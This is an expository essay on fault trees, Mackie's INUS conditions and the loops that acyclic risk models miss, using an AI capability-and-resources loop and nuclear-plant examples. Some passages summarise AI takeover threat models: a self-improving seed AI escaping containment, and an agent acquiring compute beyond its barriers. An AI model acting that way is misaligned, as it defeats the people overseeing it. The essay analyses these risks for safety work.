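# Feedback loops in AI risk scenarios and the limits of fault trees

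## Fault trees, INUS conditions and feedback loops

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways an unwanted event, such as an explosion or the accidental launch of a missile, could happen. It breaks the event into combinations of earlier events, and breaks those down in turn. Safety engineers have drawn fault trees since the early 1960s, and some researchers now apply them to the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). The causes in a fault tree all lead up towards the accident. The diagram is acyclic, which means that no event in it can be one of its own causes.

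Many AI risk scenarios contain feedback loops, in which an effect influences its own cause. For example, more capable AI systems attract money, which pays for even more capable systems. Some analysts adapt the fault tree to handle these loops. Others follow the engineer Nancy Leveson, who argues that accidents in complex systems come from inadequate control and that chains or trees of events describe them badly. Still others simulate the loops with equations.

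### How a fault tree works

According to Rausand (2005), Bell Telephone Laboratories first used fault tree analysis in 1962, to study the launch control system of the Minuteman, an American nuclear missile. The *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 2* dates the work to 1961. Boeing then developed the method further. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) report in *Fault Tree Handbook* that three trees were enough to give an overview of the whole missile: one for an inadvertent programmed launch, one for accidental ignition of the motor and one for a "fault launch". A method for calculating how likely a system is to fail came almost ten years later, according to *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis*. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, a US government assessment of accidents at nuclear power plants, made heavy use of fault trees and extended the technique.

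NASA took longer to adopt numerical risk analysis. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) attributes the delay to a calculation early in the Apollo programme, which gave the astronauts an unacceptably low chance of reaching the moon and returning safely. Because of that result, NASA avoided such calculations until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

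Construction starts from the accident. The analyst picks one unwanted outcome, the top event, and looks for its immediate causes, then for the immediate causes of those. The work stops at basic events, such as the failure of a single relay, which the analyst does not break down any further. Gates join each event to the events below it:

- An **AND gate** means that the upper event happens only if all the lower ones do. In an example from Vesely and colleagues, a plant loses its on-site direct-current power only if two diesel generators and a battery all fail.
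- An **OR gate** means that any one of the lower events is enough. A valve may be closed because of a hardware fault, a human error or a test.

Vesely and colleagues add that, strictly, only an AND gate joins causes to an effect. Each input to an OR gate is a more specific description of the output, such as "valve closed by human error" for the output "valve closed".

### A worked example

Stamatelatos and colleagues illustrate the method with a pump that fills a tank with fluid in 60 seconds. An operator starts the system by briefly pressing a start switch. When the pressure is high enough, a pressure switch opens and cuts the current to the motor relay (an electrically operated switch), which then stops the pump. As a backup, a timer opens a second relay, the supply relay, and shuts the system down if the pump has run for 60 seconds without a break. The top event is that the tank bursts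 after pumping has begun, and the analysts assume that it always bursts if the pump runs for more than 60 seconds.

Working downward, the tank can burst because the tank itself is defective (T) or because the pump runs too long. The pump runs too long if the motor relay sticks closed (M) or if current keeps reaching that relay. Current keeps reaching it only if the pressure switch fails to open (S) and, at the same time, the backup fails to cut the supply. The backup fails if the timer fails (C), the supply relay sticks (L) or the start switch sticks (B). With a plus sign for OR and a dot for AND, the tree becomes a line of algebra:

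Top event = T + M + S·(C + L + B) = T + M + S·C + S·L + S·B

The five terms on the right are the minimal cut sets. A cut set is a combination of basic events that brings about the top event, and it is minimal if nothing in it is superfluous. The failures of the pressure switch and the timer form a minimal cut set, because the tank bursts if both fail but not if only one does.

The analyst calculates the probability of the top event by multiplying the failure probabilities within each cut set and then adding the results. Stamatelatos and colleagues assume failure probabilities of 5 in a million for the tank, 30 in a million for each relay and for the start switch, and 100 in a million for the pressure switch and for the timer.

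| Minimal cut set | Probability, per million | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Motor relay sticks (M) | 30 | 86% |
| Tank is defective (T) | 5 | 14% |
| Pressure switch and timer fail (S·C) | 0.01 | under 0.1% |
| Pressure switch fails, supply relay sticks (S·L) | 0.003 | under 0.1% |
| Pressure switch fails, start switch sticks (S·B) | 0.003 | under 0.1% |

The total risk is about 35 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from one relay. (The handbook gives 34, but its percentages fit 35.) Students often jump from the burst tank to the pressure switch and miss the relay, which is why the manuals have analysts trace immediate causes one step at a time.

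This arithmetic assumes that the probabilities are small and that the failures within each cut set are independent. Adding the probabilities of the cut sets double-counts the cases in which two of them happen together, which hardly matters as long as the probabilities are small; Stamatelatos and colleagues put the limit at about 0.1. Multiplying probabilities within a cut set can produce a large error if the failures are not independent. Suppose that the pressure switch failed only because of damp, and that damp disabled the timer whenever it disabled the switch. The probability of both failing would then rise from 0.01 to 100 in a million, and the total risk would almost quadruple.

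Event trees and bow-tie diagrams also run in one direction. An event tree starts from an initiating event, such as a fire, and branches on whether each safeguard works or fails until it reaches the possible end states. A bow-tie diagram places a fault tree to the left of a central event and an event tree to its right, so it runs from causes through the event to its consequences.

### INUS conditions

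The philosopher J. L. Mackie (1965) arrived at much the same structure in *Causes and Conditions* by asking what people mean when they call something a cause. His example is a house fire that experts trace to an electrical short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could have started one. It was also not sufficient, because the house would not have caught fire without inflammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right place. The short circuit, the inflammable material and the absence of a sprinkler were sufficient together, but the other two would not have caused a fire without the short circuit.

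Mackie called such a cause an INUS condition, meaning an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of an *unnecessary* but *sufficient* condition. A is an INUS condition of a result P if "AX or Y" is necessary and sufficient for P, while neither A nor X is sufficient alone. Here A is the short circuit, X is the other conditions that had to accompany it, and Y is all the other ways the fire could have started. We can know that A belongs in the formula without knowing everything in X and Y. Saying that the short circuit caused this fire means that A and X were both present and that, as a rule, the alternatives in Y were not.

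Each minimal cut set of a fault tree corresponds to one of Mackie's minimal sufficient conditions. In the tank example, let A be the failure of the pressure switch, X the failure of the timer, and Y the list of the other four cut sets. The pressure switch failure is an INUS condition of the burst, and so is every other event in a two-event cut set. The stuck motor relay differs because it is sufficient by itself, a case Mackie covered with the phrase "at least an INUS condition".

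The two schemes also leave out similar things. Mackie judged causes against a "causal field", the background that an investigator takes for granted, such as the earth's continued existence in the case of a house fire. The analysts of the tank likewise leave out faults in the plumbing and wiring. But Mackie's formula contains every way the result can come about, whereas a fault tree contains only the faults that the analyst judges realistic. If the analyst has overlooked a cut set, each one listed is still sufficient for the accident, but the accident can happen without any of them.

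Mackie's account is a regularity theory, meaning that it explains causation by the regular connection between causes and effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021), such theories have largely fallen out of use since 1973, when the philosopher David Lewis proposed analysing causation through counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened otherwise. Regularity theories still have defenders. Andreas and Günther build on a repair by Michael Baumgartner, who required the whole regularity to have no redundant parts, in order to exclude spurious regularities. The match between Mackie's account and cut sets holds whichever theory of causation is right, because it depends only on the logic of AND and OR.

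### Why neither allows a circle

A loop in a fault tree would upset the calculation. The analyst starts with the basic events, whose probabilities come from data, and works upward, calculating each gate's value from the values of its inputs. If an event appeared somewhere beneath itself, the analyst would need to know its value before calculating it. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of a spacecraft that sends control signals to its main engine and receives signals back. Either the spacecraft or the engine can fail because the signal from the other has failed, so a tree that followed both signals would show the spacecraft causing its own failure.

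With INUS conditions, the ban on circles is an additional assumption, because the INUS relation alone can run in both directions. Mackie pointed out that if A is at least an INUS condition of P, and A has some necessary and sufficient condition, then P is also at least an INUS condition of A. By that test alone, we could call the fire a cause of the short circuit as readily as we call the short circuit a cause of the fire. He therefore added a relation of causal priority, which holds only from cause to effect. He admitted that he could not fully explain it, and he did not equate it with order in time, although he thought there was good reason to believe that causes never come after their effects. His later work tied priority to fixity, meaning that a cause is already settled while its effect is still open.

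This is hard to dispute for single events, since a fire on Tuesday does not cause a short circuit on Monday. It is harder to apply to quantities that change repeatedly, such as the temperature of a room or the cash in a bank, because the effect of one change can be the cause of the next.

### Feedback loops

In a balancing loop, a change has effects that push back against it. The standard example is a thermostat, which turns the heating on when the room cools and off again when the room has warmed up. The pressure switch and pump in the tank example also form a balancing loop. Low pressure starts the pump, which raises the pressure until the switch stops it. The fault tree for the tank represents this loop only through the ways its parts can break.

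In a reinforcing loop, a change causes further change in the same direction. Bank runs work this way. A bank lends out most of its deposits and keeps the rest in cash. If some depositors hear that the bank is in trouble and withdraw their money, its cash falls, which gives the remaining depositors a reason to do the same. A run can ruin a bank that would have survived if everyone had stayed calm, even if no component breaks and each depositor acts sensibly.

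How much a loop matters depends on its gain, which is the size of the change that returns after one trip round the loop, divided by the change that started it. Suppose that 100 people withdraw their savings from a bank, which alarms 80 more into doing the same, who alarm another 64, and so on. The gain is 0.8, and the run dies out after about 500 withdrawals (100 divided by 1 − 0.8). Now suppose that the first 100 alarm 120 others, and those alarm 144. The gain is 1.2. Ten rounds after the first withdrawals, more than 3,200 people in total have taken out their money, and the numbers keep growing until the bank runs out of cash or depositors, or until someone steps in. Both banks have the same reinforcing loop, with the same arrows, but a run fades when the gain is below one and grows when it is above one.

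A loop's behaviour also depends on its delay, the time a change takes to travel round it. In a balancing loop, delay can cause overshoot. For example, radiators stay hot after the thermostat turns off the boiler, so the room gets warmer than intended, then cools too far before the radiators heat up again. In a reinforcing loop, delay determines how quickly the change builds up. Ten rounds of the bank run take ten hours if each round takes an hour, but if each takes a month, the authorities have ten months to act.

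The AI loop is reinforcing. A company trains a more capable AI system. Customers pay to use it, and investors put in money because they expect the next one to earn more. The company spends this money on researchers and on compute, meaning the chips and electricity that training requires, and builds a still more capable system. Balancing loops may work against this. For instance, heavy demand for chips raises their price, so the same money buys fewer. The loop also has delays, since building data centres and training models takes time.

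Suppose an analyst draws a fault tree for this case, with loss of human control over an AI system as the top event. One event beneath it might be that a company has built a system capable enough to escape control. The next event down would be the company's access to very large resources, and the one below that would be the success of its capable AI systems. Unless the analyst gives each system its own date, this last event repeats one already in the tree.

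## What an acyclic model loses when causes run in a circle

### The AI loop as a pair of equations

An analyst can write the AI loop in the same algebra as the bursting tank. Let C stand for "the company has highly capable AI systems" and R for "the company has very large resources". Four basic events feed into them:

- **s**: a jump in capability that does not depend on the company's wealth, such as a lucky discovery
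- **t**: resources that do not depend on its capability, such as a government grant
- **a**: the company can turn resources into capability
- **b**: capability brings in resources, because customers and investors pay for it

The two links give two equations:

C = s OR (a AND R)

R = t OR (b AND C)

Putting the second into the first removes R:

C = s OR (a AND t) OR (a AND b AND C)

C now appears on both sides of the equation, which is the algebraic form of an event that sits beneath itself in a fault tree. Often the equation still determines C. If s is true, or if a and t are both true, C is true whatever the last term contains. If neither is the case and one of the links is broken, C is false. But if both links work and nothing from outside has started the loop, the equation reduces to C = C, which holds whether C is true or false.

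Each of these answers is a fixed point, an assignment of values that satisfies all the equations at once. In one, the company has neither capability nor resources. In the other, it has both, and each sustains the other.

To get a single answer, the analyst has to choose a starting value for C. Starting from "C false" removes the last term and leaves two minimal cut sets, {s} and {a, t}, neither of which includes b, the link that closes the loop. Starting from "C true" turns the last term into "a AND b", which adds a third cut set, {a, b}.

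This affects which precautions look worthwhile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that s has a probability of 10%, t has 20% and each link has 50%, all independent. An analyst who starts from "C false" gets a probability of 19% for C, while one who starts from "C true" gets 37%. If a regulator then halves the probability of b, the 37% drops to 28% but the 19% doesn't change, so the analyst who started from "C false" would conclude that weakening b achieves nothing.

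That analyst would be right that the loop cannot start without a push from s or t, but it can continue after the push ends. Suppose a government grant makes t true for one year. The company gains resources and then capability, and by the time the grant ends, its capable systems are bringing in money. The cut set {a, t} no longer applies, because t is no longer true, but C is still true. Only {a, b} describes this state, which could be ended by breaking either link but not by cancelling the grant.

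Which link drops out also depends on the choice of top event. If the analyst makes R the top event and starts from "R false", the cut sets are {t} and {b, s}, and link a now seems not to matter.

### Fixed points with and without loops

Equations of this kind form a Boolean network, a set of true-or-false variables in which each depends on others through AND, OR and NOT. Biologists use such networks to model genes that switch one another on and off, and much of the theory comes from that work.

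F. Robert proved in 1980 that a network without loops has exactly one fixed point, as Richard (2013) recounts in *Fixed point theorems for Boolean networks expressed in terms of forbidden subnetworks*. Aracena, Cabrera-Crot and Salinas (2020), in *Finding the fixed points of a Boolean network from a positive feedback vertex set*, give the full theorem, under which a loop-free network of n variables reaches its fixed point within n rounds of updating from any starting state. Updating the variables one at a time in a suitable order reaches it in a single pass. Fault tree analysts make this pass when they work from the basic events up to the top event, so the theorem guarantees them one answer, which does not depend on the system's earlier state.

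The biologist René Thomas proposed that a system can have several stable states only if it contains a reinforcing loop, and can settle into a lasting oscillation only if it contains a balancing loop. Remy, Ruet and Thieffry (2008) proved versions of both rules for Boolean networks in *Graphic requirements for multistability and attractive cycles in a Boolean dynamical framework*. A loop is reinforcing if it has an even number of links in which one variable pushes another the opposite way, and balancing if that number is odd. Two genes that switch each other off therefore form a reinforcing loop. This loop has two stable states, each with one gene on and the other off.

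The theorem also shows where the loop is. *Fixed points and connections between positive and negative cycles in Boolean networks* (2015) states that a network with two fixed points has a reinforcing loop in which every variable differs between them. In the AI example, those variables are C and R. If both links work, the company has both capability and resources at one fixed point and neither at the other.

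A reinforcing loop is necessary for a second fixed point but not sufficient. Remy and colleagues show this with a network of two variables, one that keeps its value and one that reverses at every step. The first forms a reinforcing loop with itself, but the network never settles because the second keeps reversing. In the AI example, the loop is still there when s is true, but "C false" is no longer an answer.

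A reinforcing loop with no outside influences, though, always has at least two fixed points. This follows from a theorem that Aracena proved in 2008, which Richard states for networks in which every variable can influence every other. Such a network has at least two fixed points if it has no balancing loops, and none if it has no reinforcing loops. A thermostat illustrates the second case. The heating is on exactly when the room is cold, and the room is cold exactly when the heating is off. If the heating is on, the room is warm, so the heating is off. If the heating is off, the room is cold, so the heating is on. No assignment of true and false satisfies both rules, and a real thermostat switches on and off indefinitely.

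An acyclic model loses less when a network's only loops are balancing ones and it has a fixed point. Aracena and colleagues proved that such a network reaches the same state from any start within n rounds, where n is the number of nodes, as a loop-free network does. A network can therefore have more than one fixed point only if it has a reinforcing loop.

The paper also uses an earlier result that the network has at most 2 to the power k fixed points, or possible answers, where k is the smallest number of variables that must be removed to break every reinforcing loop. In the AI example k is 1, so there are at most two. A risk model with ten separate reinforcing loops could have as many as 1,024, and its author would have to state ten starting values to choose among them.

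### Size, delay and accumulation

Even a complete list of fixed points leaves out how large a change becomes. As in the bank run, the result depends on the gain. If a company's capability rises by one unit, the totals for gains of 0.8 and 1.2 soon separate:

| Trips round the loop | Total change, gain 0.8 | Total change, gain 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 32 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 225 |

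Both links work in both columns, so a and b are true throughout. A loop that fades has the same equations, fault tree and cut sets as one that grows without limit.

An analyst might try to account for size by defining an event with a threshold, such as "capability has risen by at least ten units". Capability reaches this threshold on the sixth trip around the loop if the gain is 1.2, but never reaches it if the gain is 0.8. AND and OR gates cannot determine which will happen, so the analyst has to calculate that separately and enter the result in the tree as a basic event.

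Ordinary algebra does better, but only when the gain is below one. The total change x is the first unit plus whatever the loop returns, so x = 1 + gx, where g is the gain. For a gain of 0.8 the solution is 5, the value that the middle column of the table approaches. For a gain of 1.2 the solution is −5, which would mean that a rise in capability leads to a fall, but the total actually climbs forever. The equation's only fixed point is −5, and the loop never reaches it. Anyone who solves for a fixed point assumes that the system settles down, which a reinforcing loop with a gain above one does not do until something else limits it.

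Delay can matter more than gain. A loop with a gain of 1.2 and a trip time of three months multiplies a change by about 2.1 in a year, while a loop with a gain of 1.5 and a trip time of two years multiplies it by only about 1.2. Both loops appear as "a AND b" in the Boolean equations, which include neither gain nor delay.

The equations also leave out accumulation. A company that has bought chips for five years still owns them in the sixth, even if its investors have left. R, by contrast, turns false as soon as its causes do. To find out whether cutting off investment would stop the company from training its next system, an analyst needs to know how many chips it has, how many it buys each year and how quickly they wear out or become obsolete.

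These losses matter a great deal to an analyst who has to say how far the loop will go or how much time there is to interrupt it, but not to one who only wants to know which combinations of events could start it.

### INUS conditions in a circle

By Mackie's test, resources (R) and capability (C) are each an INUS condition of the other. Resources are not sufficient for capability without link a, but they are a necessary part of the combination "a AND R", which is sufficient for capability. The combination is not necessary, because a lucky discovery would also be enough. The same reasoning applies from C to R.

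C and R are kinds of event that can happen repeatedly, so a loop between them does not require any single event to cause itself. A company's capability in 2024 can bring in money in 2025, which pays for more capability in 2026. The modern version of the theory concerns kinds of event, as Baumgartner and Ambühl explain in *cna*, a guide to a software package that searches data for INUS conditions. They say their method can also model causal cycles.

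Causal circles create a problem for the combined equation because the modern theory requires every condition to be free of redundant parts. The term "a AND b AND C" is sufficient for C, but so is C alone, because anything is sufficient for itself. Removing the redundant parts deletes both links and leaves only "C if C". To keep the causal information, the analyst has to leave the two equations separate, which is also how Baumgartner and Ambühl treat structures with several effects.

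The same package's help page on R Documentation, *Detect cyclic substructures in complex solution formulas (csf)*, defines a causal cycle as a sequence of INUS conditions, each a condition of the next, that starts and ends with the same factor. The sequence C, R, C fits this definition. According to the page, observations seldom reveal whether a cycle exists, because its factors depend on one another so closely that few combinations of them occur.

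In the AI loop, if both links work and nothing interferes from outside, every company that a researcher observes will have both capability and resources, or neither. These observations fit capability bringing resources, resources bringing capability, or both. For one of the package's example data sets, the software returns 47 formulas that fit about equally well, some with cycles and some without. R Documentation suggests discarding the cyclic formulas if there are independent reasons to believe that no cycle exists. That advice is little help with AI companies, where the independent reasons favour a cycle. A researcher would do better to look for companies where an outside event changed one factor but not the other, such as a start-up that suddenly received a large grant.

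### Causal graphs with cycles

Statisticians usually represent causes with structural causal models. Such a model has an equation for each variable, which gives its value from its direct causes and some random noise, and a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect. *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2016) explains what happens when the arrows form a circle. An acyclic model always has one solution, and so gives one probability distribution for its variables. A cyclic model may have no solution, one or many. A model with one solution can end up with none or several when someone intervenes in it, for instance by fixing the value of a variable. An intervention can also give a solution to a model that had none.

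The grant in the AI example is a case of this. While the government is paying and both links work, the equations have only one solution, in which the company has both capability and resources. When the government withdraws the grant, the equations gain a second solution, in which the company has neither. The company will in fact keep both, because a loop that is already running keeps running, but the equations don't include the history needed to tell which solution is right. This is a serious loss, because people build causal models largely to predict the effects of decisions like withdrawing the grant.

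In *Cyclic functional causal models beyond unique solvability with a graph separation theorem*, Ferradini, Gitton and Vilasini (2025) discuss the simplest possible circle, in which A copies B and B copies A. Any probability distribution in which A and B are always equal satisfies these equations. To choose one, they propose cutting the loop and inserting a new variable at the cut, with all its possible values equally likely, then keeping only the cases in which the new variable matches the one it replaced. This turns the cyclic model into an acyclic one with a filter at the end, an idea they adapted from quantum teleportation. The method works for every cyclic model with at least one solution and finitely many possible values for each variable.

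If A and B can each be only true or false, the rule gives each solution a probability of one half. For the AI loop, with both links working and no outside push, it would give an even chance that a company has both capability and resources. The rule completes the mathematics but doesn't supply the missing history, so that figure shouldn't be used to assess a real company, whose accounts and products show whether the loop is running.

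Cycles also interfere with d-separation, a standard method for using a graph to tell which variables are independent once the values of certain others are known. Ferradini and colleagues note that d-separation can fail in cyclic models even when the solution is unique, and they offer a replacement. Exchanging the fault tree for a Bayesian network, a graph in which each variable has a probability that depends on its direct causes, does not solve the problem, because the network must also be acyclic, although it can represent failures that are not independent, which the simple arithmetic of cut sets cannot.

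### Loops in published AI risk diagrams

One of the first fault trees for AI was about a feedback loop. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) present ASI-PATH, a model of a scenario in which people build a "seed AI" that can improve its own hardware or software. Each version designs a more intelligent successor, until one far exceeds human intelligence, gains the power to dominate the world and causes a global catastrophe.

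Six conditions must all hold for the top event to occur. Three of them give an AI the necessary power: superintelligence of this kind is possible, someone creates a seed AI, and containment fails. The other three make it use that power destructively: human attempts to give it safe goals fail, it does not develop safe goals by itself, and nothing deters it.

Barrett and Baum's tree places the self-improvement loop under the condition that containment fails. They distinguish a "hard takeoff", which is too fast for people to intervene, from a "soft takeoff", which is slow enough to allow it. They divide each into three cases, in which the AI has more hardware, develops faster hardware or develops better software. The tree has no cycles because each case is a single event that covers every pass through its loop. It represents differences in gain and delay only through the split between hard and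 soft takeoff.

This simplification is legitimate, since every fault tree stops somewhere. But when an AI gradually acquires more hardware, the links from hardware to capability and from capability to hardware share one box, so the tree cannot show what would happen if someone broke only one of them. Barrett and Baum mention such a case when they suggest that people with enhanced abilities might control an AI's access to the equipment for making hardware. The model could represent this only as a lower probability for the whole box. Someone also has to estimate the probability of each box, and the estimate depends on the gain and delay that the box does not show. Barrett and Baum leave these estimates to future work.

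Takeoff speed also affects attempts to make an AI's goals safe. Some researchers hope to do this through training while the AI is improving itself, which Barrett and Baum point out requires a soft takeoff. The speed of the loop therefore influences two of the six conditions, containment and the attempt to make goals safe, so multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent would give the wrong answer.

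The ASI-PATH tree has a gate marked "AND/OR?" where it is unclear whether an AI needs all of several safety measures or only one. Barrett and Baum propose calculating the result both ways, perhaps assigning a probability to each. An analyst who does not know a loop's starting value could do the same and report the results for "C false" and "C true" side by side.

They conclude that analysing this risk is not fundamentally different from analysing other technological catastrophes. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, are more doubtful about fault trees, which they think can prove insufficient because an AI system can create paths to failure that nobody has drawn. They object mainly to missing cut sets, which could occur in a system without loops. They mention that AI systems, like nuclear control systems, have complex feedback loops,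 and engineers have used fault trees for nuclear control systems for decades.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) illustrates various techniques with short AI examples. One is a bow-tie diagram whose central event is that people lose effective control over a powerful AI agent. The causes on the left include "rapid, recursive self-improvement", and the consequences on the right include "AI acquires new resources". An AI could use new resources to improve itself further, but a bow-tie diagram can't show a consequence feeding back into a cause.

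The missing arrow affects the safeguards too. Touzet and colleagues list three barriers between the causes and the loss of control: adversarial testing, limits on the AI's computing resources, and tools for understanding its internal workings. An AI that acquires new computing resources has escaped the second. If it then improved itself, only two barriers would remain, but the diagram would still show all three.

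## The case for keeping the fault tree

Reliability engineers have dealt with loops in fault trees for about fifty years. Nuclear power plants contain many loops, because pumps need electricity and generators need pumps. Chemical plants have controllers that adjust valves in response to the temperatures those valves affect. Engineers draw fault trees for both, and they can do so because each trip round a physical loop takes time. Every event in the loop therefore has earlier causes, and an analyst who knows the system's initial state can list them without circular reasoning.

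How to treat a loop in a fault tree depends on the kind of loop. In mutual support, two systems keep each other working. In regulation, a controller pushes a quantity back towards a target, so the loop is balancing. In growth, each pass around the loop adds to the one before, as in the AI loop. Mutual support and growth are both reinforcing, but in mutual support each system either works or fails. Engineers have far more practice with mutual support and regulation than with growth.

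### Systems that need each other

A diesel generator in a nuclear plant needs cooling. The cooling system runs on electricity, which in a blackout comes from the diesel. An analyst who draws separate fault trees for the diesel and the cooling may not notice this loop. But when the analyst joins the trees, "diesel fails" appears beneath itself, and most programs for finding minimal cut sets cannot handle the loop.

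Large models contain many of these loops. *Logical Loop Breaking Method in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jung, Yang and Ha, 2005) reports 2,650 in a single fault tree for core damage at Ulchin 3 and 4, two nuclear reactors in South Korea.

The oldest remedy is to cut the loops by hand. The analyst writes a second version of one system's tree, leaves out the link that closes the loop, and uses this version wherever the original would create a loop. Yang, Han and Jin show how this can go wrong in *Treatment of Logical Loops in PSA for Risk Based Decision Making*. Their simplified model of a CANDU reactor, a Canadian design, has five loops among its support systems. In one loop, the service water system needs electricity, and the normal electricity supply needs service water unless a backup for the water works.

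In a correct analysis of their model, one cut set for core damage after a routine disturbance consists of failures of the compressed-air equipment, the backup for the service water, and the emergency power. The air failure stops the service water. With no backup, this stops the normal electricity supply, and there is no emergency power to replace it. Cutting the loops by hand gave the same cut set without the air failure. This is wrong because the backup matters only if the service water has stopped, and neither of the remaining failures stops it. An analyst would get the same wrong answer by assuming from the start that the service water had failed.

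Because of the error, the hand-cut model also overstated the importance of the backup and understated that of the electrical equipment, although Yang and colleagues caution that they used assumed failure rates. A bad cut can also remove a genuine cut set. Staff might then take one system out of service for maintenance, wrongly believing that no other system depends on it. Cutting by hand doesn't always produce such errors, but different analysts may cut in different places. Jung and Han (2005) suggest in *Development of an analytical method to break logical loops* that this inconsistency could be a major source of uncertainty in fault tree analysis.

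Yang and colleagues compared manual cutting with two other methods, which agreed with each other. One is iteration, in which the analyst first assumes that no support system depends on any other and finds the cut sets of each. The analyst then puts these into the full equations, finds the cut sets again, and repeats both steps until the cut sets stop changing. Someone has to review the results after every round, which takes a lot of work.

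The other is an analytic method that researchers at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute published in 1997 and built into their software. The program works down from the top event and deletes any branch that returns to a system it has already passed. In Jung and colleagues' example, system A needs B, B needs C, and C needs both A and B. A can fail by itself, because B fails by itself, or because C fails by itself and causes B to fail. The other branches trace C's failure back to A or B, so the program deletes them.

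Jung and colleagues justify these deletions with the equation X = a + bX, where X is the failure of a system, a stands for causes outside the loop, and b stands for the links around it. If a happens, X happens. If only b happens, the equation becomes X = X, which leaves X undecided, just as C = C left C undecided in the AI loop. A cut set must be enough to cause the top event, so b doesn't qualify, and the solution is X = a. In the AI example, this is the same as starting from "C false".

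### Standby and running

Deleting the branch is right if the machine was already running when the trouble began, but it can be a mistake if the machine still has to start. *Characteristics of a Circular Logic and Its Treatment* (Lim, Han and Yang, 2007) illustrates this with two loops through the same backup diesel at Ulchin 3 and 4.

One loop involves starting the diesel, which stands idle until the plant's control system sends it a signal. The control system can draw power from a battery or a distribution panel, but the diesel powers the panel. If the battery fails before the diesel starts, the control system has no power to send the signal, and the diesel never starts. The analyst should therefore set "diesel fails" to true where the loop closes, which leaves the battery as the control system's only source of power.

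The other loop involves ventilation. The diesel's room needs cooling, and the cooling equipment runs on the diesel's electricity. The diesel can start without cooling and then power the equipment, so the analyst should set "diesel fails" to false here, which removes loss of diesel power as a cause of cooling failure. The same event needs to be set to true in the first loop.

Lim, Han and Yang (2011), in *How to Avoid the Generation of Circular Logic in a FTA*, work through the algebra for a generator and one supporting system. In simpler letters than theirs, let G be the failure of the generator and H the failure of the supporting system. Each can break by itself (g and h). The loss of H stops the generator only if m also happens, and the loss of G stops the supporting system only if k also happens:

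G = g + m·H

H = h + k·G

Substituting the second equation into the first gives G = g + m·h + m·k·G. This has the same form as the equation for C in the AI loop, and the last term again contains the quantity being solved for.

| | Generator on standby | Generator running |
|---|---|---|
| g | Generator breaks | Generator breaks |
| m | Manual start fails | Built-in cooling fails |
| h | Device that sends the start signal breaks | External cooler breaks |
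| k | Internal electricity source fails | Internal electricity source fails |
| Value of G in the last term | True | False |
| Minimal cut sets | {g}, {m, h}, {m, k} | {g}, {m, h} |

Failure of the internal electricity source affects a generator that is waiting for a signal, but not one that already powers its own cooler.

Jung and colleagues handle the standby case differently but get the same result. They treat start-up loops as mistakes in the model, which an analyst should correct by hand before software breaks the remaining loops. In one example, a charger normally supports the battery used to start a diesel. In a blackout the charger has no power, so they remove it from the tree, which has the same effect as setting "charger fails" to true.

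*Identifying and resolving circular logic in fault trees* (2013) describes how analysts broke the loops in a model of an entire plant, the AP1000, an American reactor design. Many loops arose because one system needed a second in order to start, and the second needed the first to keep running. The analysts wrote software to find the loops, chose where to break each one, and tested the changes before altering the main model. They created or modified about seventy links between support systems. The American standard for these analyses required them to break the loops without making the plant look more dangerous than necessary or safer than was justified.

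The rule about starting states also applies to the AI loop. The analyst should start from "C true" if a company's AI systems already earn the money to build their successors, and from "C false" if the company is new and has no product or money.

The analyst still has to apply the rule to each loop separately, and the right treatment can change during an accident. A generator that starts, stops and has to start again needs both treatments. The rule is enough for loops of mutual support but not for loops of growth, because the cut sets leave out the gain.

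### Control loops and the nitric acid cooler

A controller is harder to represent than a pair of systems that support each other, because it cancels disturbances and the analyst has to find the ones it might fail to cancel.

Lapp and Powers (1977) published an algorithm for building fault trees of such systems, and their example, a plant for cooling nitric acid, became a standard test. Hot acid flows through a heat exchanger, where water cools it. A sensor measures the temperature of the acid as it leaves, and a controller opens or closes the water valve to keep that temperature steady. If the water supply fails completely, a separate trip system shuts off the acid.

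The analyst begins with a directed graph, in which arrows run from each variable to those it affects. In *Rules For Modelling In Computer Aided Fault Tree Synthesis* (Hunt, 1992), changes in a variable take one of five values: 0 for normal, 1 or −1 for a moderate rise or fall, and 10 or −10 for a large one. Each arrow has a gain on the same scale. For example, if higher air pressure closes a valve, the arrow from pressure to flow has a gain of −1.

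The graph contains loops, but the finished fault tree doesn't. Where the algorithm finds a control loop, it inserts a ready-made piece of tree, known as an operator. Hunt worked on FAULTFINDER, a program from Loughborough University that uses similar templates. In its template for a regulated quantity, such as the temperature of the acid, the quantity can leave its target in four ways:

- A disturbance occurs while the control loop is stuck.
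- The control loop itself moves the valve the wrong way, for instance because the sensor gives a false reading.
- The disturbance is too large for the controller to correct, such as a complete loss of cooling water.
- A fault misleads the controller. A leak between a flow sensor and its valve, for example, can make the flow seem high when too little is getting through.

A template can also include a controller that works properly. In Hunt's tree for the cooler, the top event is too much cooling water flowing to the heat exchanger. One cause is that the acid arrives unusually hot and the controller correctly opens the valve. A fault tree can therefore show how correct behaviour leads to an unwanted event, if the analyst has chosen that event and has the right template.

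The same template would work for a regulator that limits an AI company's computing power when its systems become too capable. An analyst would look for a breakthrough that happened while the regulator was inactive, limits the regulator loosened by mistake, progress too fast for any limit to offset, and capabilities the regulator's tests missed.

### The exclusive-or dispute

The exclusive-or gate G7 in Lapp and Powers's tree for the cooler started a controversy. An exclusive-or gate is true when exactly one of its inputs is true, so an additional failure can make the top event less likely, which is impossible in an ordinary fault tree. For example, one fault might heat the acid while another cools it by the same amount.

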